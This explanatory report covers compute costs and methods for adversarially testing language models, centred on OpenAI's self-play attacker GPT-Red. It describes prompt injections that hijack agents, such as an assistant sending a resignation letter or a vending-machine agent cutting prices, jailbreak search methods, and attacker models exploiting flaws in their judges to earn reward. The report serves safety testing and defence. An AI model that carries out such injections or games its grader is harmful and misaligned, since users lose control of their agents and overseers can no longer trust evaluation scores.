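# Access to compute for adversarial testing of AI models, and safety testing as a public good

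## What is adversarial testing, and where does it use compute?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, to find failures before someone exploits them. The systems are mostly large language models, programs trained to predict text that now answer questions, write software and handle email. Testers look mainly for two kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in something the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming message, and the model follows it against the wishes of its user or developer.

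*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces adversarial testing to simulations that the US military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. When AI models were first tested this way, people played the attacker, and now other AI models increasingly do. The compute (computing work) required ranges from what a handful of graphics processors can do to the scale of some of the largest runs that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to further train models that can already predict text.

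### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

The usual alternative to red teaming is a benchmark. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes benchmarks as tests that put the same predetermined prompts to every model and score the answers automatically. The group ML Commons released one in April 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Because every model gets the same prompts, observers can rank the models. This is harder with red teaming because each exercise has its own attacks.

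The list stays the same whatever the model answers, but an adversarial tester reads the answer and changes the next attempt. Researchers who attacked image classifiers had already made adapting in this way a condition of a fair test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on such attacks, defines an adaptive attack as one the attacker builds after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to adapt again.

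Adapting an attack to the defence can raise the attack success rate, which in these studies is the share of test cases in which an attack worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported rates near zero, and got above 90% against most of them. They assumed an attacker with plenty of compute and chose the method most likely to beat each defence, so their results are close to a worst case. Other studies found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on the small open model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack worked in 21.7% of cases, averaged across defences, and the strongest adaptive one in 41.8%. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that held a fixed attack's success rate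 near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. A good score against a fixed list of attacks is best treated as it is in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), as a baseline that can miss what a well-resourced adversary would do.

### One automated test, step by step

Suppose a developer puts a four-digit number in an assistant's hidden instructions and tells the assistant never to reveal it. A tester wants to know whether the instruction holds, and sets a second AI model to find out. The second model is the attacker model. The assistant is the target model, which some papers call the defender. The test then goes round a loop:

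1. The attacker model proposes a message. Its first one simply asks for the number.
2. The tester's software sends the message to the target, which declines.
3. A judge scores the reply. A few lines of code will do, since they only have to look for the four digits.
4. The attacker model gets the reply and the score, and writes a new message. This time it asks only whether the number is even.

The loop stops when an attack works or the budget runs out.

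The judge can already go wrong at the fourth step. If the target answers that the number is even, it has revealed part of the secret, but a search for four digits records no success. A language model acting as judge could catch the leak, but it takes more compute to run and makes mistakes of its own. It might, for instance, count a number that the target had made up. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker in training can earn its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the judge rather than in the target. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

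Attack success rates also depend on what the tester counts. Ofcom divides successful prompts by all prompts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an account of OpenAI's strongest attacker model, reports the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Suppose an attacker sends 20 messages to each of 100 assistants, each with a different secret. If 50 assistants reveal their secret exactly once and the other 50 never do, the success rate is 50% of scenarios but 2.5% of attempts (50 of 2,000).

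### Six bills

Each part of the loop uses compute. A tester may first train the attacker, though a ready-made model with suitable instructions can also attack. Testers who train one mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. Developers use the same technique in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Training compute is the computation used to change a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training an attacker also takes compute beyond these changes, because every practice attempt needs a reply from the target and a verdict from the judge. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, in which an attacker with 280 billion weights was spread across 128 machines with Google's AI chips, and 80% of the weights were frozen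 to save memory.

Running the finished attacker, the target and the judge takes inference compute, which grows with the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues cite a method that refines a single short string over 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target at each step, for a total of 256,000 queries. The compute used by the target also depends on its task. A chatbot gives one reply, while an agent that works through a browser may take dozens of steps before the tester knows whether the attack worked. The judge can be much smaller than the other two models. Perez and colleagues used one with 1.4 billion weights, 1/200 the size of the target.

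Then someone has to build the training environments where the attacker practises. These are simulated tasks with a rule for scoring success. The secret number is among the simplest. An email assistant needs a simulated inbox, working tools, a plausible task from its user and a definition of a successful attack. Language models can do part of this work. Beutel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate attack goals with matching yes-or-no questions for the judge, and ended up with 4,664 training examples and 1,102 test examples for prompt injection.

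The last cost is staff, and in a modest exercise it can exceed all the others. Ofcom estimated that a fictional social media service would need 143 person-days across 12 people to test a new chatbot for one type of harm with 10,000 prompts. It left out compute because it expected the extra cost to be immaterial for most services, but added that small firms and independent testers without their own machines might pay more.

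The total is a simple sum:

Total cost = training the attacker + environments + people + attempts × (attacker + target + judge, per attempt)

In an invented example with round numbers, training the attacker costs $200,000, environments cost $50,000 and people cost $100,000. The tester makes 100,000 attempts, each costing 5 cents for the attacker, 4 cents for the target and 1 cent for the judge. The attempts cost $10,000 in total, and the whole test costs $360,000. With a ready-made attacker, the test would cost $160,000. If the target were an agent that cost $4 per run instead of 4 cents, the attempts alone would cost $406,000, more than training, environments and people combined.

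Developers often support testers with API credits, which are prepaid use of their models over the internet. In the first version of the example, credits for the target would cover only $4,000 of the $360,000, or $10,000 if the attacker and the judge ran on the same developer's models. The tester pays for training once and can then use the attacker on the next target.

### From human red teams to trained attackers

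The early red teams for AI models were made up of people. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. The same year, Anthropic released 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which Ofcom says took 324 crowdworkers eight months to produce. Anthropic also found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, which suggests that each successful attack would take people more and more hours.

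Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, had by then tested a chatbot without writing any questions by hand. They prompted a language model to write 500,000 conversation-opening questions, passed them to the chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7% of attempts. A question-writing model one-fortieth the size reached 4.3%, so a larger model gave no advantage when it was only prompted. A model trained with reinforcement learning drew offensive replies in over 40% of attempts, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It kept exploiting one weakness, which is of little use to a developer who wants to find others.

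Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI worked on that problem by giving the attacker a different goal for each attack and rewarding it for departing from its own earlier attempts. In jailbreak tests against GPT-4 Turbo, an attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning succeeded in 96% of attempts, but its attacks had almost no variety (a diversity score of 0.02). An untrained attacker had a diversity score of 0.24 but succeeded in 1% of attempts. The full method succeeded in 79%, with a diversity score of 0.14. On prompt injection, a harder task, it succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, smaller than their target. Results varied considerably between training runs.

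Since late 2025 the training runs have become much larger. That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described attackers that the company had trained to hijack its own browser agent, starting from its frontier models and using large amounts of reinforcement learning. The attackers found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. GPT-Red, which followed in July 2026, was trained through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which attacker and target models train against each other. Wallace and colleagues report that the training used compute on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

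### What a tester can see

How strong a test can be depends on the tester's access to the target as well as on money. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, following *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The table applies this scheme.

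| Access | What the tester can do | What it adds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Send messages and read replies | Finds failures that an ordinary user could cause | Black-box |
| Raw reasoning | Read the model's working before its answer | Helps tell a refusal from an inability | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each next word or part of a word was | Gives more accurate estimates than sampling replies | Grey-box |
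| Fine-tuning | Train the target further on the tester's own data | Draws out abilities that normally stay hidden | Grey-box |
| Weights and internal activity | Inspect and alter the model's internal states | Allows attacks and checks that text alone cannot support | White-box |

In the secret-number test, a tester who can see only the model's text gets two refusals and learns little from comparing them. Token probabilities might show that the second message made the first digit of the secret a hundred times more likely to appear, which would help the tester choose which line of attack to pursue. Better access can therefore save compute by reducing the number of attempts.

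Most outside testers have only black-box access, the lowest level, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls typical of current third-party evaluations. Whether that is enough is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, with the advantage that the results show how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient for rigorous audits. The answer depends largely on the claim being tested. A tester needs only an outsider's access to show that an outsider can break a product. A developer's claim that attacks rarely work is harder to check from outside because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, sampling replies cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. A black-box search that finds no successful attacks may have been too shallow.

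Test results also depend on which version of the model testers use. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that only the released product fully represents the safeguards users encounter, but by then users already have it. Earlier versions let testers find risks before release, but later safeguards may make the results obsolete.

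A developer has all of this access to its own models, and the compute as well. OpenAI writes that its attacker can read reasoning traces that the company does not show to external users, and that this gives it "an asymmetric advantage" over adversaries. A developer has the same advantage over outside testers, the people and organisations that test a model without working for its developer. Yet many people besides the developer rely on the results. A published finding that an assistant leaks private email comes close to a public good, which is something that people can use without leaving less for others and that no one can practicably be stopped from using. Because the finding protects users whether or not they helped pay for it, each of them has little reason to pay. If strong testing needs a developer's resources, it is unclear who else can check the developer's claims.

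## How did OpenAI train its attacker model GPT-Red, and what did the compute buy?

OpenAI built GPT-Red to find prompt injections that work against its models and to produce attacks for training the next model. In July 2026 it published test results and described the training method in some detail, but it disclosed very little about what the training cost and kept the model in-house.

### The forerunner in the Atlas browser

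Much of GPT-Red's design dates from December 2025, when OpenAI described the attacker it had trained against the agent in its Atlas browser. This model could send a draft attack to a simulator, which ran the browser agent as if it had come across the draft during a real task and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise and resubmit the draft several times before choosing a final version.

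OpenAI gave three reasons for using reinforcement learning. It can handle delayed rewards, which matters because an attack on an agent may take many steps to succeed or fail. The company could also train its frontier models directly as attackers, so the attackers would improve whenever the models did. The method could also use more compute for both searching and learning. Earlier automated attackers had mostly provoked simple failures, such as getting the target to output a particular phrase. The new attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent further against the new attacks and gave the updated version to all Atlas users.

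OpenAI then trained stronger attackers, each with more compute. Wallace and colleagues write that they used these precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's accompanying announcement lists GPT-5.3 as the first.

### One round of self-play

In GPT-Red's training, the targets learned at the same time as the attacker. Both sides started from models that could already reason well, and the training software then repeated the same round:

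1. It draws a training environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one target model from a pool.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call such as a web search, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the target send out a secret key. The attacker also gets some background, typically the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target and revises it. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version, and the software discards the trial runs.
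4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the final attack and lets the target carry on from that point.
6. Both sides get a score. The attacker earns its reward by reaching its goal, the target by resisting and completing the user's original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of both models.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting, and the attacker controls the text of one email in the inbox. If the attacker tries 20 drafts before it submits, the target has to run 21 times to produce one scored attack. The target's score also includes whether it completes the user's task, because an assistant that refused to open any email would be immune to the attack but wouldn't move the meeting.

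The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real adversary could do. GPT-Red may change a single tool result or a few ordinary files, but not, for example, the file that holds a user's standing instructions for the agent. The checks can also enforce a length limit or require the attack to match the format of the text it replaces. Some checks are plain code and others are language models.

Jailbreaks are harder to score because code can rarely decide whether a reply is harmful. Instead, a rubric is used to measure how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise that score and the target to lower it. Wallace and colleagues discard attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to translate or reword it, since the reply would give the user nothing new.

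None of this fully stopped attackers from exploiting the judge. In one task, the target had instructions to avoid symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit such edge cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company changed the grading for later tests to make them harder to exploit.

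### Do the trial runs pay off?

The trial runs in step 3 use inference compute, and Wallace and colleagues tested whether this was a good use of it. They took an internal model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests and, without training it further, prompted it to attack a GPT-5-series target. The tasks came from IH-Challenge, a collection in which the target must follow a developer's instruction and the attacker writes a lower-ranking message to make the target break it.

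In one condition, called best-of-N, the attacker made N independent attempts. In the other, it made N queries in sequence and could read each result before writing the next attack. The attack success rate, here the share of tasks in which at least one attack worked, rose with the number of queries in both conditions. It was higher with sequential queries, especially when N was large.

GPT-Red learned elaborate ways to use this access. It has a terminal and a tool for querying the target, so it can write a program that sends many variants of an attack at once. In one published example, the target had to pick out the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote five variants and ran each five times. Four worked every time and the fifth worked once, so GPT-Red could choose a reliable one to submit.

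### Why one target is not enough

In preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often ended up using only one narrow class of attacks. This happened because repeating an attack that reliably worked on that target earned the full reward, while trying a new one might earn nothing. The question-writing model that kept using the word "invisible" had the same problem, which Beutel and colleagues addressed by rewarding variety.

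Wallace and colleagues instead trained the attacker against many models, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. No single style would work on all of them, so the attacker did better by probing each one for its weakness. To check this, they trained an attacker against nine targets with frozen weights, then replayed each target's successful attacks against the other eight. The attacks often depended on the target they had been written for, which is good evidence that the attacker adapted to its opponent. The evidence that GPT-Red also varies its attacks on any one target is weaker, because it rests on the researchers' reading of the attacks rather than on a diversity score like the one Beutel and colleagues used.

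Training the targets alongside the attacker also mattered. When only the attacker trained, it became good at breaking the target it practised on, but it did worse on others and was more likely to collapse. When both trained, the attack success rate rose as the attacker found an approach and fell as the target learned to resist it, and then the attacker moved on. Simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones late. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the target, so they had not forgotten old weaknesses while learning new ones.

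Another experiment trained some targets against a prompted attacker with frozen weights, some against a frozen attacker that could also query them, and some through self-play. The self-play targets improved fastest and ended up the most robust on direct injections (attacks that arrive in the chat itself) that they had not trained on.

These controlled runs were much narrower than GPT-Red's own training, using a smaller GPT-5-series target and only the IH-Challenge tasks. They support self-play as a method, but they cannot show how much of GPT-Red's strength came from the size of the final run. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-Red with a version trained the same way on, say, a tenth of the compute, and Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

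### What went into the full run

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best frontier model at the time, so GPT-Red could reason, write code and use tools before it learned to attack. The compute that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red covers only the additional training and excludes what was used to make GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also adapted most of the environments from the very wide range of tasks it already had for training its models to do useful work. To turn a task into an attack environment, the software interrupts the target at some point and lets the attacker edit part of what the target is about to read. The tasks include web research, email and calendars, coding, and the kinds of functions that outside developers connect to OpenAI's models. In some environments the attack has to be an image, which GPT-Red makes with OpenAI's image generator.

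GPT-Red can query the target only a limited number of times. It sometimes sees the full record of what the target did after reading the attack, and often the token probabilities too. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but Charnock and colleagues classify access to token probabilities as grey-box.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues describe the run as the largest published reinforcement learning run for safety. They spent part of the compute on ordinary training tasks to keep GPT-Red good at following instructions, working interactively on code and being honest. OpenAI doesn't say how many operations the run took or what it cost in dollars.

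OpenAI did publish a compute figure for a different automated search, which looked for universal jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests. According to the system card, that search used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, or about a month's work for a thousand such chips. The figure gives an idea of how much compute OpenAI will put into adversarial testing before a release, but not of how much GPT-Red used.

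### What the training added to GPT-5.5

GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, so comparing the two is the best available measure of the effect of the extra compute. The best-known test used an internal replica of a public contest from late 2025 in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks from the scenarios and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1, one of the contest's original targets.

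GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it could write only one attack and had no access to the target, and much better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red did better still, succeeding in 84% of scenarios compared with 13% for humans, according to OpenAI's announcement. It beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, and also tended to make more queries.

Training therefore explains only part of the gap between 13% and 84%. Another part comes from feedback and repeated tries, which improved GPT-5.5 without any change to its weights. The conditions may also have differed. The human contestants had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply, and the description of the replica does not mention this requirement.

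A second test compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 more directly. Both used the same software to attack a coding agent built on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios where the aim was to extract private data. They could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what they had learned from earlier ones. Each attacker ran three times from scratch. On the easier scenarios, the two made similar progress for the amount of text they produced. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Ten scenarios are a small sample, but the results suggest that GPT-Red's training made the difference on the hard cases, and that a tester who only wants to know whether an agent has obvious weaknesses may get most of the answer from a good model with a prompt and repeated access.

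Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-Red on a small, real business. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents do practical jobs, had installed an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, Vendy, chats with customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red was given a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the live agent. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the result.

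The vending machine result shows that attacks found in simulation can work on a deployed product even when the attacker does not fully know its model and software. But the test covered only one system, which the simulation closely mirrored. Nobody reported how a person or a prompted GPT-5.5 would have done with the same simulation, so the test doesn't show how much of GPT-Red's success required the training.

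OpenAI also credits its attackers with discovering new kinds of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found one that disguises planted text as the target's own reasoning, and this attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell described the same weakness in a separate 2026 paper, so it could be found without GPT-Red's training run.

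Smaller or less specialised attackers could also find examples of prompt injections that copy themselves from one message or file to another, once researchers knew what to look for. OpenAI first found these injections in June 2026 while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* ("AI version of worm attack appears"), a 2026 article in the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, describes a follow-up in which a GPT-Red-style attacker built on GPT-5.4-mini found two of the published examples. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding software, found a third. OpenAI had seen no such attacks outside its training environments.

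### What GPT-5.6 gained

The compute also produced training material. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks and mixed them into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. To test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back entire datasets and all of agentic coding from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

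Other results look far better. The system card, updated in August, reports GPT-Red's success against the GPT-5.6 models, and TechRepublic gives the exact percentages in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct injections against Sol, the flagship model. For indirect injections, which reach the model through outside content such as web pages or emails, the rate was 3.77% for Sol and slightly lower for the cheaper models, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

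These results use different tests and different ways of counting:

| Target | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red in the contest replica | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red in scenarios similar to the contest's | Successful attacks divided by all queries to the target | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red in direct injection tasks | Successful attacks divided by all queries to the target | About 0.05% |
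| GPT-5.6 | Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Average across the attacks in each test | 11% to just under 50% |
| GPT-5.6 | Saved human attacks from the contest | Saved attacks that succeeded | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

The first two rows use different measures, so they don't show a fall from 84% to under 4%. If every attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0377)^50, or about 85%. This calculation shows only that the two scores could come from equally secure models. It doesn't estimate GPT-5.6's failure rate by scenario, because real attempts are not independent and some scenarios are much harder than others. Similarly, for direct injections, at a 0.05% success rate per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

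The evidence that the models improved is stronger. Wallace and colleagues ran the indirect exercise on each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, scored it the same way each time, and found that the attack success rate fell with every release, to below 4%. Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 but succeeded less than 10% of the time on Sol. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of the system card's fixed set of known attacks through search and developer functions, GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7%, and Sol resisted 91.0%. Because a model that does less is easier to protect, OpenAI also tested general abilities and excessive refusals, and found that the gains had not made either worse.

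It is harder to tell how much of this is due to GPT-Red, because successive GPT models differ in many ways and OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The lowest rates also come from tests with GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had been trained on. GPT-Red could still adjust its attacks from one query to the next, but its own training had ended before GPT-5.6 was trained to resist it. An attacker trained afterwards against GPT-5.6, or one built by someone else, would be a harder test. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help train stronger attackers, which suggests that they do not consider the current rates the lowest achievable.

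The indirect exercise left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so the rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. As TechRepublic points out, the rates measure success in OpenAI's test environments rather than the probability of a breach, and independent testing is still needed to see how well they apply elsewhere.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

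### Where GPT-Red is weak

GPT-Red had less training on image attacks, jailbreaks and attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. The system card describes it as particularly strong at prompt injection, but good results there do not necessarily carry over to the other areas.

During training, the software also chose the attack's goal and where to place it, and GPT-Red wrote the text. A human tester can start earlier, by noticing that a product reads a type of file nobody had thought of as dangerous. In a footnote to their comparison with the contest, Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human testers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

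OpenAI therefore uses people and GPT-Red together. Its researchers told MIT Technology Review that they sometimes give the model an attack that a person found and have it search for all the variations. In the same article, Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the results promising and said it would be useful to work out where human testing is most needed.

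### Could an outsider repeat it?

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries cannot use the abilities it trained into the attacker. This works only if others cannot easily build their own. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the paper's lead authors, told MIT Technology Review, "It's not a trivial thing that someone else could easily do". The team said it had worked on the model for more than a year using OpenAI's compute.

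The self-play procedure itself is public, and an outsider could follow the seven steps with other models. Several of the inputs are not public:

- **Weights.** GPT-5.5's weights are closed, so an outsider would have to start from an open model or from whatever further training OpenAI allows its customers.
- **Environments.** GPT-Red practised on tasks converted from OpenAI's own post-training data, which an outsider would have to replace.
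- **Targets.** Self-play updates the targets as well as the attacker. An outsider can send queries to a commercial GPT model but cannot retrain it after each round, and OpenAI's internal models are out of reach altogether.
- **Feedback.** GPT-Red often saw token probabilities and sometimes a full record of the target's run. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from outside users.
- **Compute.** The run was as large as the reinforcement learning stage of a production model.

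This makes Choquette-Choo's claim plausible for a copy of GPT-Red at full strength, although the claim comes from a company with an interest in it and no outsider has published an attempt at that scale. The claim is less plausible for a weaker attacker that is still useful. GPT-5.5 matched the human contestants with a single attempt and did about as well as GPT-Red on easy scenarios, and a small model trained in the same style found attacks that OpenAI thought worth publishing. Researchers outside the company have also trained attackers through self-play on a much smaller scale. They most likely still can't match GPT-Red on the hard cases, where it kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5 stalled.

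## How does attack success grow with compute and with the attacker's ability?

GPT-Red had a highly capable starting model, specialised training and plenty of inference compute for each attack. An outside tester may have only one of these. A university group might have a capable open model but no budget to train it, or a small model and enough computing time to train it against a single target for months.

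Wallace and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of specialised training when they compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5. Other researchers have studied general capability, specialised training and inference compute in more detail, mostly on smaller or older models. An attacker far less capable than its target nearly always fails in some of their experiments and nearly always succeeds in others.

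### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested the role of general capability across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The 22 attackers were open models that nobody had trained to attack. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safety-trained models usually refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals with a short round of further training. This training changed the attackers' scores on a general knowledge test by at most four percentage points.

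The attackers followed instructions for four published methods that imitate human testers, for example by rewording a request after each refusal. They made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attack success rate here is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, using the most successful method for each pair of attacker and target.

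Capability was measured by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. An attacker's success rate, averaged over all targets, rose almost linearly with its score. The best attacker scored about 62% on the exam. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target declined slowly as the target's score approached that level, and fell fast above it.

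To describe the pattern for a single target, Panfilov and colleagues converted every percentage p to log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points can mean a large difference in ability. They then fitted a straight line:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

b sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores, and k sets how steeply that rate changes with the gap between their scores. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages.

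For the open model Qwen-2.5-72B, which scored 63%, the published coefficients are k = 2.05 and b = 2.83. Suppose the attacker is Qwen-2.5-7B, a model about a tenth of the size, which scored 46%:

1. The attacker's log odds are ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16, and the target's are ln(0.63 / 0.37) = 0.53.
2. The gap is −0.16 − 0.53 = −0.69.
3. The log odds of success are 2.05 × (−0.69) + 2.83, or about 1.4.
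4. The success rate is 1 / (1 + e^−1.4), or about 80%.

The same calculation for other attackers gives these points on the curve, which are predictions and not observed results:

| Attacker against Qwen-2.5-72B | MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model equal to the target | 63% | 0 | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | −0.69 | 80% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 31% | −1.33 | 52% |
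| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 15% | −2.27 | 14% |

An attacker can therefore be clearly weaker than this target and still break it on most requests. Attack success starts to rise steeply when the attacker's ability is still well below the target's.

The curve's position depends heavily on the target's safety training. Llama-2-7B scored 21% on the exam, but its coefficients (k = 1.18, b = −4.15) imply a success rate of only 12% for an attacker that scored 62%. That estimate is rough because the fit for this model is poor, but all four of the earliest Llama models in the study resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues note that the Llama 2 models also had a reputation for refusing harmless requests.

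The attack method also mattered. Among methods using a similar number of queries, one that branches into several variants and keeps the most promising ones held up best across large gaps. Giving the attacker a stronger judge did not raise the success rate over 25 attempts. It only helped pick out the best attempt, which a tester can do afterwards.

The main problem for testers limited to weaker models is interpreting failed attacks. A successful attack proves a weakness whatever model wrote it, but when a weak attacker finds nothing, the target may be secure or the attacker may be too weak to break it. At gaps beyond −3.5, roughly the distance between scores of 15% and 85%, success rates never exceeded 20%. A tester who keeps the same attacker for years would see success rates fall as targets improve, and could mistake this for better safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues expect the same to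 happen to human testers.

The curve is a limited guide to current models. Its newest targets date from early 2025, and it covers only jailbreaks, not prompt injection. It also fits the strongest targets poorly, explaining only 29% of the variation in success rates against OpenAI's o3, compared with 79% against Qwen-2.5-72B. MMLU-Pro does not measure skill at attacking. Scores on its social science questions tracked attack success more closely than scores on its science and engineering questions, which may mean that persuasion matters, though the researchers call this speculation.

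The most important limitation is that all the attackers were general models following instructions. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker than expected from its exam score.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

The best evidence for that possibility comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones as it began to win. While choosing a move, it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply.

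The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

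They trained a second attacker against the patched version. This attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training it took about 2,200 chip-days, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs. An exam score for Go, if one existed, would have placed them far below KataGo, and a capability curve would have predicted almost no wins. Extra inference compute doesn't explain their success either. The second attacker did best when it searched between 128 and 600 positions per move, and searching more did not help. Its strategy was simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo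 bot, without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The old attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against that version for another 1,155 chip-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

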